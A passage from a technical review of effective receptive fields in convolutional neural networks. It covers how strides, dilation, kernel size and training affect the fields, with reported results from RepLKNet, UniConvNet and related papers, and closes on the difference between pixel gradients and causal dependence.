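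These figures hold for equal weights, or for the variance of the gradient under random weights. A map of root-mean-square gradients would have a sigma of 39 pixels, and training can change either value.

Strides also change the ratio of ERF size to TRF. Without them, a stack of 3×3 layers needs 105 layers to reach a TRF of 211 pixels, and its ERF size is only 37 pixels. In a network like VGG-16, each new stage roughly doubles both sigma and the TRF, so their ratio levels off. If VGG-16 had more stages like its last three, the ERF size would settle at about 55% of the TRF. The square-root law still holds within a stage, where the jump is constant.

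### Measurements with strides and dilation

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo et al., 2016) tested stride and dilation on a network of 15 ordinary convolutional layers. In one version, three of the layers had a stride of 2, and in another, three had dilations of 2, 4 and 8. The maps show a much larger effective receptive field in both cases, but the paper gives no widths.

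If the kernels are 3×3, as in the paper's other simulations, the variance rule gives a sigma of 3.2 pixels for the original network, which has a TRF of 31 pixels. With the dilated layers, sigma grows by a factor of 2.5 to 8.0 pixels, while the TRF grows by a factor of only 1.7 to 53 pixels. The position of the dilated layers doesn't affect these values, because dilation leaves the jump at 1.

The position of the strided layers strongly affects sigma. If the three strided layers come last, only the final two layers work at a jump greater than 1, and sigma is 4.7 pixels. If they come first, the other twelve layers work at a jump of 8, and sigma is 22.9 pixels.

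The map for the dilated network is also rectangular, which Luo and colleagues describe as typical of dilated convolutions. The layer with dilation 8 accounts for two thirds of the variance, too much for the central limit theorem to give a good Gaussian approximation. Along one row, the influence 8 pixels from the centre is about 82% of the central value, compared with 61% for a Gaussian with the same sigma. Multiplying two of these flat-topped profiles, one for each axis, gives a field closer to a square than the round field produced by Gauss profiles.

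Luo and colleagues point out in their supplement that subsampling followed by ordinary convolutions is equivalent to keeping the grid at full resolution and dilating every later kernel. The strided network computes fewer output positions, but each has the same receptive field as in the dilated network. Luo and colleagues add that when the receptive field grows exponentially, a network needs many more layers before its influence looks clearly Gaussian.

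The most recent measurement of a strided network is in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), which reports the sigma of the central position at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages, averaged over 5,000 COCO photographs. Sigma grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, close to the stride ratio of 2.

The variance rule predicts similar growth for the torchvision ResNet-50 without its skip connections, with sigmas of 6, 13, 33 and 51 pixels for the four stages. The ratios between successive stages are 2.1, 2.5 and 1.6. The field therefore roughly doubles per stage on average (2.05), but the ratios vary because the third stage has six blocks and the fourth only three.

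The paper uses its measurement to design a module for object detectors, which combine a fine grid of features with a coarser one. Before matching the two, the module averages 2×2 blocks of positions on the fine grid, which the paper argues aligns their ERFs. By the variance rule, averaging two neighbouring positions at a jump of 8 adds only 16 to a variance of about 177. This raises the fine grid's sigma from 13.3 to 13.9 pixels, still far below the coarser grid's 33. The averaging therefore matches the grids' spacing much better than their ERFs. In one detector, it raised average precision from 38.2 to 38.4.

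### Dilation that doubles at every layer

A network can reach a wide TRF with few layers by doubling the dilation at each layer. With 2-wide kernels and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and so on, a path either stays where it is at each layer or moves by that layer's dilation. Every whole number can be written in binary in exactly one way, so in a network of n layers exactly one path reaches each of the 2ⁿ pixels in the field. If the weights are equal, every pixel has the same influence and the ERF fills the TRF.

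With 3-wide kernels, a path can also move in the other direction, and some pixels have several paths. Three layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 give the following path counts along a row:

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, **1**, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1

The receptive field is wide, but the central pixel, in bold, has only one path, while the pixels on either side have three. More layers increase this difference. A path ends at the centre only if its moves add up to zero. Every dilation except the first is even, so a move in the layer with dilation 1 would make the sum odd, and the path must stay still there. The remaining dilations are all multiples of 2, and dividing them by 2 gives the same problem with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument shows that the only path to the centre is the one that does not move in any layer.

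A pixel next to the centre has one path for each layer in the stack, because an offset of 1 can be written as 1, 2 − 1, 4 − 2 − 1 and so on. In two dimensions, a diagonal neighbour has the square of that number of paths, which is 36 in a six-layer network, compared with one for the centre.

These counts make some measures of size unreliable. The usual threshold, 4.55% of the central value, would include every pixel in the TRF, since each has at least as many paths as the centre. Sigma does not depend on a single reference pixel. For n layers with k-wide kernels, the variance is (k² − 1)(4ⁿ − 1)/36 and the TRF is (k − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) + 1. As n grows, their ratio tends to

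$$\frac{\sigma}{\text{TRF}} \to \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{k-1}}.$$

The ratio of ERF to TRF is 0.24 for 3-wide kernels and 0.29 for 2-wide kernels; a flat field also gives 0.29. The ERF therefore remains a constant share of the TRF regardless of depth. In a plain stack of 3-wide layers, the ratio falls to 0.09 after 20 layers and keeps falling.

### Gridding

The uneven path counts are a mild form of gridding. In its severe form, all the layers have the same dilation, as when three 3-wide layers with dilation 2 give path counts of 1, 0, 3, 0, 6, 0, 7, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0, 1. In two dimensions, only 49 of the 169 pixels in the TRF then have any path to the unit, and the unit next to it depends on none of those 49. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, can produce a grid pattern in its output if it predicts neighbouring labels from separate sets of pixels.

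Ding and colleagues measured in 2022 how much repeated dilation can reduce accuracy. They replaced the 3×3 layers of MobileNet V2, a small classifier, with either larger kernels or dilated 3×3 kernels that span the same width. These layers are depthwise, so each kernel is applied to only one channel. The sigmas in the table are calculated for a single layer at a jump of 1.

| Kernel | Dilation | Width spanned | Sigma of one layer | ImageNet accuracy |
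|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 71.76% |
| 9×9 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 72.67% |
| 3×3 | 4 | 9 | 3.3 | 57.23% |
| 13×13 | 1 | 13 | 3.7 | 72.53% |
| 3×3 | 6 | 13 | 4.9 | 51.21% |

The dilated layers have the widest influence and by far the lowest accuracy, so a wide field is not enough for high accuracy. Ding and colleagues attribute the loss to lower capacity, since a dilated kernel is a large kernel with most of its weights fixed at zero. Gridding probably contributes as well, because consecutive layers with a dilation of 4 can reach only every fourth position. Padding adds to the problem. MobileNet's last grid is 7×7, so all eight outer weights of a dilated kernel at the centre fall on zeros, and only the central weight contributes to the output.

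One remedy is to avoid dilations that are each a multiple of the one before. With 3-wide kernels and dilations of 1, 2 and 3, the path counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. This removes the dip at the centre and shrinks the TRF only from 15 pixels to 13. Dilations of 1, 2 and 5 give a TRF of 17 pixels, and no pixel has more than two paths.

Another way to reduce the pattern is to add ordinary, undilated layers. Adding one 3-wide undilated layer after layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 gives the centre input 7 paths to the output and each adjacent input 6. In the 15-layer network of Luo and colleagues, twelve undilated layers smooth out the pattern almost completely.

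Ding and colleagues expect mixing convolutions with different dilations to overcome the drawbacks, but they leave this to future work. In 2016, Luo and colleagues had suggested going further by using sparse connections that do not lie on a grid.

### Larger kernels or more layers

Sigma grows only as the square root of the number of layers because each layer adds an independent step, and these steps partly cancel, so it is their variances that add. Doubling the number of layers therefore raises sigma by 41%. Doubling the kernel width roughly doubles sigma for all but the smallest kernels, because it roughly doubles the length of every step.

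Replacing a large kernel with a stack of small ones that has the same TRF narrows the ERF. Three 3×3 layers and one 7×7 layer both have a TRF of 7 pixels, and Simonyan and Zisserman based VGG-16 on this equivalence. But the variance is 2 for the three small layers and 4 for the single large one, so the large kernel's sigma is 41% larger. The following calculation compares stacks that all have the same sigma, 8.9 pixels.

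| Kernel | Layers needed | TRF in pixels | Depthwise weights per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 120 | 241 | 1,080 |
| 5×5 | 40 | 161 | 1,000 |
| 7×7 | 20 | 121 | 980 |
| 11×11 | 8 | 81 | 968 |
| 31×31 | 1 | 31 | 961 |

Reaching a given effective receptive field with larger kernels takes fewer layers but about the same number of weights, because a kernel's variance and its number of weights both grow as k². Larger kernels have a further advantage in residual networks, where most of the gradient bypasses most of the branches, so adding layers widens the field even less than the square-root law predicts.

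Depthwise convolutions make large kernels practical, because the 1×1 convolutions that mix the channels account for most of the computation. In RepLKNet, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to as much as 31×31 increased the number of parameters by 10.4% and the number of arithmetic operations by 18.6%.

### Measurements on RepLKNet

Ding and colleagues make the same case for large kernels and add that very deep networks are hard to train. They compared the ERFs of two ResNets with those of RepLKNet-13, which has 13×13 kernels in all four stages, and RepLKNet-31, whose four stages have kernels of size 31, 29, 27 and 13. Each table entry is the share of a 1,024-pixel image covered by the smallest central rectangle that contains a given share t of the log-scaled influence. The last column, added for comparison, shows a field in which every pixel counts equally.

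| Share t | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | RepLKNet-13 | RepLKNet-31 | Flat field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 30.2% | 43.2% | 50% |
| 99% | 22.4% | 34.4% | 96.3% | 98.6% | 99% |

The text of the paper gives 23.4% for ResNet-101 at t = 99%, while its table gives 22.4%, the figure used here.

The side of the rectangle grows by about 10% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 for the three smaller values of t, but by 24% at t = 99%. The added layers therefore seem to strengthen the faint outer part of the field more than its core. The logarithm exaggerates that outer part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

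ResNets and RepLKNets also differ in their blocks, non-linearities and training, so the large gap between them cannot all be attributed to kernel size. The two RepLKNets share one design, and the rectangle at t = 50% is 20% wider for RepLKNet-31 than for RepLKNet-13, although its kernels are more than twice as large in the first three stages. RepLKNet-31's field was already nearly flat over the image, which left little room for a larger increase. A RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels would be a better baseline, but Ding and colleagues do not report its ERF.

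Zhang, Ding and Yue (2024), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels*, came closer to isolating kernel size. They mapped the receptive fields of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 and found much wider fields in versions of the same networks with large kernels. They also point out that adding a 3×3 layer simultaneously widens the field, combines simple patterns into more complex ones, and makes the network deeper. Their architecture, UniRepLKNet, separates these effects by using a few large kernels to widen the field and small kernels for the rest.

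### What the wider field does for accuracy

Ding and colleagues trained versions of RepLKNet with different kernel sizes on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them to segment scenes in the ADE20K dataset. They measured segmentation accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Kernel sizes in the four stages | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|
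| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 82.11% | 46.05% |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 82.73% | 48.05% |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 83.02% | 48.35% |
| 31, 29, 27, 13 | 83.07% | 49.17% |

Over the whole range, classification improves by 0.96 points and segmentation by 3.12. Increasing the kernel size from 3 to 7 accounts for about two thirds of each gain. Beyond 13, classification hardly improves, while segmentation gains another 0.82 points.

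The variance rule suggests why classification accuracy levels off. Even if skip connections halve the variance, RepLKNet-13 has a sigma of about 220 pixels, almost the full width of the 224-pixel training images, so larger kernels mostly reach into the padding. Ding and colleagues suggest that segmentation gains more because labelling a pixel depends more on its surroundings, and because networks with large kernels rely more on the shapes of objects and less on their texture.

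Later networks show the same pattern. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) compiles results for three networks with about 30 million parameters each. ConvNeXt-T has 7×7 kernels, SLaK-T approximates 51×51 kernels with pairs of long, thin ones, and PeLK-T reaches 101×101 by sharing weights. Their ImageNet accuracies are 82.1%, 82.5% and 82.6%, and their ADE20K segmentation scores are 46.0%, 47.6% and 48.1%. Segmentation again gains several times as much as classification, although the networks differ in more than kernel size.

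Large kernels can also reduce accuracy when a network lacks skip connections. Ding and colleagues found that removing the skip connections from MobileNet V2 lowered accuracy from 71.76% to 68.67% with 3×3 kernels, and from 72.53% to 53.98% with 13×13 kernels. They observed that without skip connections the network had difficulty capturing local details. Skip connections preserve paths with small receptive fields alongside those with large ones.

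Small kernels help in a similar way. Ding and colleagues trained a 3×3 kernel in parallel with each 13×13 kernel, then added its weights to the centre of the larger one. This raised accuracy from 72.53% to 73.24% without changing the final network's structure.

They also examined one of the trained 13×13 kernels. With or without the extra 3×3 kernel, the weights were largest at the centre and generally decreased towards the edges. Such a kernel has a smaller variance than one with equal weights, so the rule overestimates how much a trained large kernel widens the field.

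### Wide fields that stay Gaussian

Wang and Xi argue that closer pixels should matter more, and that networks such as ResNet-101 perform well despite a narrow ERF because influence declines steadily with distance, as in a Gaussian. In their maps of SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, the field is wide but influence does not follow this pattern. Some distant positions stand out for no clear reason, or near and far pixels have similar influence.

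UniConvNet combines kernels of moderate size. Each module divides its channels into four groups. The first group passes through a 7×7 depthwise convolution, and the module multiplies the result, position by position, by another projection of the same group. It then joins this product to features from the second group, where a 3×3 kernel extracts small-scale detail. The combined channels go through the same steps with a 9×9 kernel and the third group, then with an 11×11 kernel and the fourth. Some channels pass through all three large kernels and others through only one or two, which gives the centre of the receptive field more weight than the edges.

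UniConvNet-T has 30 million parameters and reached 84.2% on ImageNet and 50.3% on ADE20K. UniRepLKNet-T, which is about the same size, reached 83.2% and 48.6%. The fairest comparison is with FlashInternImage-T, which reached 83.6% and 49.3%, because UniConvNet adds its module to a closely related design. The module may therefore account for about 0.6 points in classification and 1 point in segmentation.

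It is less clear that the Gaussian shape is responsible. Wang and Xi tested other kernel sizes in the same module, with these results:

| Version | Kernel sizes | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy with 7, 9, 11 | Largest kernel's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniConvNet-A | 7, 11, 31 | 76.0% | 77.0% | 85% |
| UniConvNet-A | 7, 9, 29 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 87% |
| UniConvNet-P1 | 7, 11, 31 | 79.4% | 79.6% | 85% |
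| UniConvNet-N2 | 27, 29, 31 | 81.8% | 82.7% | 38% |

The last column is calculated as if the three kernels were consecutive layers with equal weights. For 7, 9 and 11, the largest kernel's share is 48%. In the first three rows, one kernel dominates, so the field should be far from Gaussian. Accuracy is also lower in these rows, though by only 0.2 points in UniConvNet-P1. The kernels of 27, 29 and 31 contribute almost equally, so their combined influence on an unlimited grid should be at least as Gaussian as that of 7, 9 and 11, yet their accuracy is 0.9 points lower.

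Grid size could also explain all four rows. Most of the network's layers work on a 14×14 grid, where no two positions are more than 13 apart. A 27-wide kernel covers this whole grid from any position, and the outer weights of a 29- or 31-wide kernel touch only padding. These tests therefore cannot separate the effect of a non-Gaussian field from that of kernels too large for the grid.

Moderate changes in kernel size made little difference in UniConvNet-T, where kernels of 5, 7 and 9 gave 84.1% accuracy, as did kernels of 9, 11 and 13. In a version with a 3×3 depthwise convolution alongside, replacing the module with a single 7×7 depthwise convolution lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 82.1%. The module also differs from a single convolution in its multiplications and its mixture of scales, either of which could improve accuracy without changing the shape of the receptive field.

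## How training changes the effective receptive field

The variance rule assumes that a kernel's weights are equal or random, but trained weights are usually neither. Ding and colleagues examined trained 13×13 kernels and found the largest weights at the centre, which narrows the effective receptive field. However, the first measurements of networks before and after training showed that the field grew.

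### Two ResNets before and after training

In 2016, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared the ERFs of two ResNets at the start and end of training. The first network had 17 residual blocks, with no pooling or strides, and classified CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, with a test accuracy of 89%. Its TRF was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its ERF grew significantly during training but still did not fill the image. The paper shows this growth in a pair of maps but gives no widths.

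The random walk predicts a small initial field here. If the branch and the skip connection contribute equally in every block, 17 blocks of two 3×3 layers have an ERF size of about 15 pixels. If the branches contribute less in deeper blocks, as they do in networks with batch normalisation, the ERF size is about 8 pixels.

The second network labelled every part of a street scene from the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and halved the grid four times, which gave it a TRF 505 pixels wide. During training, the diameter of its ERF grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150, or from about 20% to 30% of the TRF's width and from about 3% to 7% of its area.

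Luo and colleagues suggested that standard initial weights may give a network a bad starting bias, because they make the effective receptive field too small and training has to enlarge it. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the growth meant much, since the field might have to grow for the network to improve at all, and nothing prevents it from growing at least somewhat. A better experiment would have compared several initialisations. The small initial field would be a real handicap if a network that started with a wide field learned faster or ended up more accurate, but it would matter little if all the networks reached the same width and accuracy.

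Another reviewer asked for the same measurement on a network without skip connections, and a third asked for a comparison of trained networks of different depths. The published paper contains neither experiment.

### How far the weights can stretch the field

Training can change how influence is distributed within a kernel but not the kernel's size, which limits how much the effective receptive field can grow. The variance of a k-wide kernel is at most ((k − 1)/2)², reached when all the weight is split evenly between the two outermost positions. The table compares this maximum with the variance for equal weights, which is the same as for random weights of equal scale.

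| Kernel width | Variance with equal weights | Largest possible variance | Maximum increase in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 50% |
| 31 | 80 | 225 | 68% |

Strides multiply both variances by the same factor, so a plain network of 3×3 layers can widen its field by at most 22% in this way. The calculation assumes that the steps in different layers are independent. Training could break that assumption, for example by linking channels that all shift the signal left.

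The CamVid field grew by about 50%, more than a change in the shape of 3×3 kernels could produce under this assumption. The skip connections are a more likely cause. Untrained residual branches can carry a small share of the gradient, and the variance of the field is proportional to that share. If training made the branches carry 2.25 times as much, the field would widen by 50% even if the kernels kept their shape. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much of the gradient went through the branches, so this explanation is untested.

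One initialisation proposed to widen the effective receptive field starts with any standard random weights, then scales them down at the centre of each kernel and up towards the outside. In one dimension, if the outer weights of a 3-wide kernel have twice the scale of the middle one, the variance rises from 2/3 to 8/9 and the standard deviation, sigma, rises by 15%.

In the extreme case, all the weight goes to the four corners of the kernel. Luo and colleagues found this too aggressive, because a network with so many weights at zero learns slowly. It would also cause severe gridding, because every step of the walk would move one pixel along both axes. After 20 layers, only 441 of the 1,681 pixels in the TRF would have a path to the unit.

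Luo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the milder version, using several random seeds. They report that training was 30% faster "in a few cases", but that the benefit was not always significant. One reviewer, who had seen a comparison of training speeds in their reply, described it as a clear improvement, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The paper does not report the ERF of the networks trained this way, so it does not show whether starting with a wider field led to a wider field after training. They also point out that the field remains Gaussian whatever the weights within the kernel, so the method can only partly solve the problem.

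### Smoother filters

*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes a change in the kernels that could affect the effective receptive field. A trained classifier is less sensitive than an untrained one to small deformations of the image, such as a slight shift of an ear or a wheel. A network can lose information about exact positions by averaging over neighbouring pixels, which a convolutional layer does if all the weights in its kernel are the same.

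To look for this averaging, the study breaks each 3×3 kernel into nine patterns, ranging from constant to rapidly alternating, and measures the average strength of each. Independent random weights contain all nine equally, on average. After VGG-11, an 11-layer relative of VGG-16, was trained on CIFAR-10, the slowly varying patterns dominated in layers 2 to 6, but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. After training on ImageNet, they dominated in every layer except the first.

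The study then isolates the effect with an artificial task. Each image is blank except for two bright pixels, and the task is to determine whether they are closer together than a fixed distance. Small movements of the pixels do not change the answer, so averaging up to that distance is a good solution. In networks trained on this task, the constant pattern grew much larger than the others in layers 1 to 7. Randomly rewiring the channels barely changed the layers' sensitivities, which suggests that all the channels behaved in much the same way.

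These results support the assumptions behind the theory, which replaces the first layers of the trained network with a single channel that has equal positive weights and no bias. In this model, one bright pixel spreads into the same Gaussian as in the diffusion argument, with a width A that grows as √k after k layers. The derivation also requires many layers and an image much wider than the distance the signal can spread. The experiments used 3-wide kernels, about 10 layers and images about 32 pixels wide. By the paper's estimate, the signal spreads 3√10, or about 9.5, pixels, so the images are only about three times as wide as the spread.

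Two predictions of the theory can be checked without measuring a receptive field. Moving the bright pixel by one position shifts the Gaussian slightly, and a wider Gaussian overlaps more with its shifted copy. The Gaussian's height is proportional to 1/√k and its slope to 1/k, so the squared change caused by the shift, divided by the squared size of the signal, falls as 1/k, or as 1/A².

Random noise behaves differently because the first ReLU removes its negative values, and the positive remainder doesn't cancel when later layers average it. Meanwhile, the signal weakens as it spreads, so relative sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to A. The trained networks matched both predictions over most of their depth, but in untrained networks neither sensitivity changed with depth.

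This is good evidence that training can turn convolutional layers into averaging layers. But the study does not compare the field's width before and after training. It also defines the effective receptive field as the region over which a single input pixel spreads, whereas Luo and colleagues trace the gradient back from a single output. For one channel without strides or active ReLUs, the two definitions give the same shape, apart from a reflection.

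### Why smoothing can narrow a plain network

In a network without skip connections, equal positive weights should give a narrower gradient map than random ones. Suppose 100 paths link the central pixel to a unit and one path links a pixel near the edge. If every path has the same positive weight, the central gradient is 100 times as large as the one near the edge. With random signs, most of the 100 contributions cancel, so the central gradient is typically only about 10 times as large.

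Taking the square root of the path counts makes the map for random weights √2 times as wide as the map for equal weights. Changing a plain network's weights from random to equal would therefore narrow its effective receptive field by 29%, even though equal weights turn each kernel into an averaging filter.

In a deep residual network, the same change can widen the field, because the contributions of its many long routes no longer cancel. In Veit and colleagues' 54-block network, the estimated length of a typical route rises from 3.4 to 11 branches. After allowing for the factor of √2, the field would be about 28% wider.

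This calculation is rough and holds the strength of each branch constant, but it could explain why training widened the effective receptive field in Luo and colleagues' two ResNets and would not necessarily do so in other networks. Testing a network without skip connections, as the reviewer requested, would have checked this explanation directly.

### A weather network that started wide

The clearest case of an effective receptive field that narrowed comes from a network without skip connections. In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) trained a network called GREMLIN to estimate what a weather radar would measure, using three infrared satellite channels and a map of lightning. GREMLIN is a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks the grid in steps and then enlarges it again. U-Nets normally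 have skip connections between the two halves, but Hilburn and colleagues switched them off because the connections improved the results only slightly.

In one study, the effective receptive field was most spread out before training. In two briefly trained networks, it was more concentrated at the centre. The final network, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), kept some of that focus, but its field had spread out again somewhat. All four fields fitted within a box 53 pixels wide, about 160 kilometres on the ground.

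GREMLIN's architecture helps explain why its ERF starts wide. The network has only six 3×3 layers, and one of them works at a jump of 8, so a few long steps cover most of the TRF, which is roughly 50 pixels wide. For equal weights, the variance rule gives a sigma of about 9 pixels. For the absolute gradients of an untrained network, sigma is √2 times larger, about 12 pixels. The corresponding ERF size of 54 pixels would fill the whole TRF, leaving almost no room for growth during training.

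Hilburn and colleagues approximated the effective receptive field with SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. They used 100 noisy copies and chose noise as large as the whole range of the inputs, so that the map would depend less on the particular weather scene. They do not report the fields' widths. The four networks started from different random weights, so their maps do not show how a single network changed during training. Hilburn and colleagues say they ran many more experiments and found the same trend.

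The surrounding pixels still mattered even though the field was narrower. Replacing every 3×3 kernel with a 1×1 kernel, so that each prediction used only the pixel itself, considerably increased the network's errors for strong radar echoes. Thunderstorms are small compared with the 768-kilometre images, and the useful context seems to lie fairly close to each pixel.

Further training can also narrow a residual network's effective receptive field. Fine-tuning did so in most of the ResNets that Kim and colleagues measured, although the test photographs also changed.

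### Fixed and movable kernels

Two comparisons of kernel types show how much the architecture limits what training can do. In the first, *Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (Pintea, Tomen and colleagues, 2021) uses kernels whose size is learned along with their weights. Each kernel is a weighted sum of a Gaussian and its derivatives. Changing the width of the Gaussian smoothly stretches or shrinks the whole kernel, so gradient descent can adjust the width like any other parameter.

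In one experiment, small U-Nets were trained to segment pictures of clothing at the original size and enlarged two and four times. The effective receptive field of the networks with learnable kernels grew with the images, while that of an ordinary U-Net with 3×3 kernels stayed roughly constant. The ordinary network also became much less accurate on the larger objects.

The 3×3 network's effective field stayed constant because its TRF left it little room to grow. Based on the layer list, the TRF is 32 pixels at the end of the encoder, the half that shrinks the grid, and only about 50 at the output. The clothing pictures are 28 pixels wide at the original size and 112 when enlarged four times, so no set of weights could make the field cover an entire enlarged shirt. The constant field therefore does not show that training leaves the field unchanged when it has room to grow. Pintea and colleagues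 found that ordinary U-Nets could match the accuracy of the learnable version once they had larger kernels or more layers.

ResNet-101's effective receptive field stayed local after training, even though its TRF is about 1,000 pixels. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *InternImage*, mapped the network's gradients before and after training on ImageNet, starting from a point on a dog's eye. Before training, the field covered a small area around the eye. Afterwards it was still centred there, but the gradients were weaker and sparser.

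Their own network, InternImage, behaved differently. It uses deformable convolutions, in which a 3×3 kernel still reads nine positions, but a small additional layer computes those positions from the image. Before training, the network had not learned useful shifts, and the field was concentrated around the eye. After training, the field remained fairly small in the first two of the four stages and covered the whole image in the last two.

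The contrast is striking, but Wang and colleagues show it for only one point in one photograph and give no widths. They attribute the maps to the B version of InternImage in the caption but mention the S and L versions in the text. InternImage also differs from ResNet-101 in normalisation, non-linearities and block design. Deformable kernels are the most plausible reason for the global field, because they remove fixed kernels' limit on the length of each step.

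### What decides the direction

The range over which the task requires information is the best-tested influence. In Lan and colleagues' 2025 study of crystal grains, the three groups of networks differed only in prediction time, so the longer times must have caused the wider fields. Pintea and colleagues' experiments with learnable kernels support the same conclusion, because only the image size varied. On handwritten digits, the learned kernel width was 2.82 pixels for images enlarged twofold, compared with the 2.81 predicted by scaling up the width learned at 1.5 times the original size.

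Pintea and colleagues also come close to varying only the architecture, because their two kinds of U-Net had the same layout and training data. However, besides having an adjustable size, the learnable kernels differ from ordinary ones because they can only form smooth shapes. ResNet-101 and InternImage differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of any one difference.

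The argument about initialisation rests mostly on logic. With De and Smith's recommended starting point, the initial field is as narrow as the architecture allows, so any use of the residual branches has to widen it. GREMLIN's initial field nearly fills its TRF, so training can do little except narrow it. Between these extremes, training should widen the field if it starts smaller than the region the task requires and narrow it if it starts larger.

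Luo and colleagues varied the initialisation alone, but reported only its effect on training speed. Testing whether the starting width has a lasting effect would require training the same network on the same task from narrow and wide initial fields, and measuring the ERF throughout.

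## When a pixel's gradient and its role come apart

All these measurements, before and after training, are averages of input gradients, which describe how a unit's response changes when a pixel changes slightly. People who look at an ERF map often want to know instead whether what the pixel showed caused the unit's response. Four statements about a pixel and a unit are easy to confuse.

| Name | Statement | What bears on it |
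|---|---|---|
| Reach | For some image, changing the pixel changes the unit | The TRF, which rules it out for every pixel outside |
| Sensitivity | On this image, a small change to the pixel changes the unit | The input gradient on this image |
| Average sensitivity | Over many images, small changes to the pixel change the unit appreciably | The ERF |
| Dependence | On this image, the unit would have had a different value if the pixel had shown something else | Neither field, nor the gradient |

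To say that a prediction depends on a pixel, we must also say what the pixel would have shown instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a network's prediction among its inputs, and distinguishes two ways of treating a pixel as absent. One is to replace it, either with a fixed value such as black or with values from other images. The other is to average the prediction over all images that agree with this one on the remaining pixels. The two give the same answer only if the pixels are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

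The choice of definition can even determine whether a pixel outside the TRF counts as important. Suppose a unit takes one pixel as input, and a second pixel outside its TRF always has the same brightness as the first. Replacing the second pixel doesn't affect the unit. But anyone who knows the second pixel's brightness can work out the unit's value, so a definition based on the information pixels carry about the unit would count the second pixel as important. In what follows, "dependence" therefore means dependence under replacement. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes this causally, treating the pixels as causes that can vary independently and the classifier as the mechanism that turns them into a label. In its example, a classifier misses a tumour in a brain scan, and the method looks for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels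 that would produce the label "tumour".

### Which statements imply which

A nonzero gradient implies reach, because slightly changing the pixel in that image changes the unit's output. Dependence implies reach for the same reason. Average sensitivity implies sensitivity on at least some images, but not necessarily on any given one.

Reach implies sensitivity somewhere, but possibly not on any real image. If changing a pixel from a to b changes the unit's value f, then

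$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_a^b \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx,$$

so the gradient must be nonzero at some brightness between a and b. The images with those brightnesses may look like nothing in the dataset, and the average over photographs can still be zero.

A unit's gradient with respect to a pixel does not determine how much the unit would change if that pixel were replaced. If the gradient is nonzero, some tiny change to the pixel will affect the unit, but a particular larger change may have no effect. A larger change can also have a large effect when the gradient is zero.

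### Five small units

The following units are simple enough to check by hand.

| Unit | Inputs | Value | Gradient | After a larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 when x = 0 |
| ReLU(x + y − 1.5) | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 0 for both | 0.5 when y = 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 | 0 for both | 1 when x = 0, but 0 when both are 0 |
| \|x − 0.5\| | x = 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 when x = 0.25 |
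| z + 5b | b = 0 on every image | z | 5 for b | z when b is set to black |

The unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 it is saturated, so its gradient is zero even though its entire value comes from x.

When x = 1 and y = 0, the unit ReLU(x + y − 1.5) outputs 0 and both gradients are zero, yet raising y to 1 raises the output to 0.5. Setting either input back to 0 then lowers the output by 0.5. These two drops add up to 1, twice the unit's output, so the drop from removing one pixel can't be read as that pixel's share of the response.

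With 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), either input alone is enough to keep the value at 1. A researcher who removed pixels one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the value to 0.

A network can use two ReLUs to build the unit |x − 0.5|, which measures how far a pixel's value x is from mid-grey. Its gradient is 1 when the pixel is brighter than mid-grey and −1 when it is darker. If the pixel is bright in half the images and dark in the other half, the signed gradients average to zero, even though the unit is sensitive to the pixel in every image. A nonzero gradient also doesn't guarantee that a given replacement will change the output. For example, changing x from 0.75 to 0.25 leaves the output at 0.25.

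The input b in the last row could be a pixel in a border that is black in every photograph. Its gradient and average gradient are both large, but it carries no information because it never varies. Training may not remove this gradient, because a convolutional layer uses the same kernel at every position, so the kernel's weights depend mostly on the rest of the image.

### Many weak pixels

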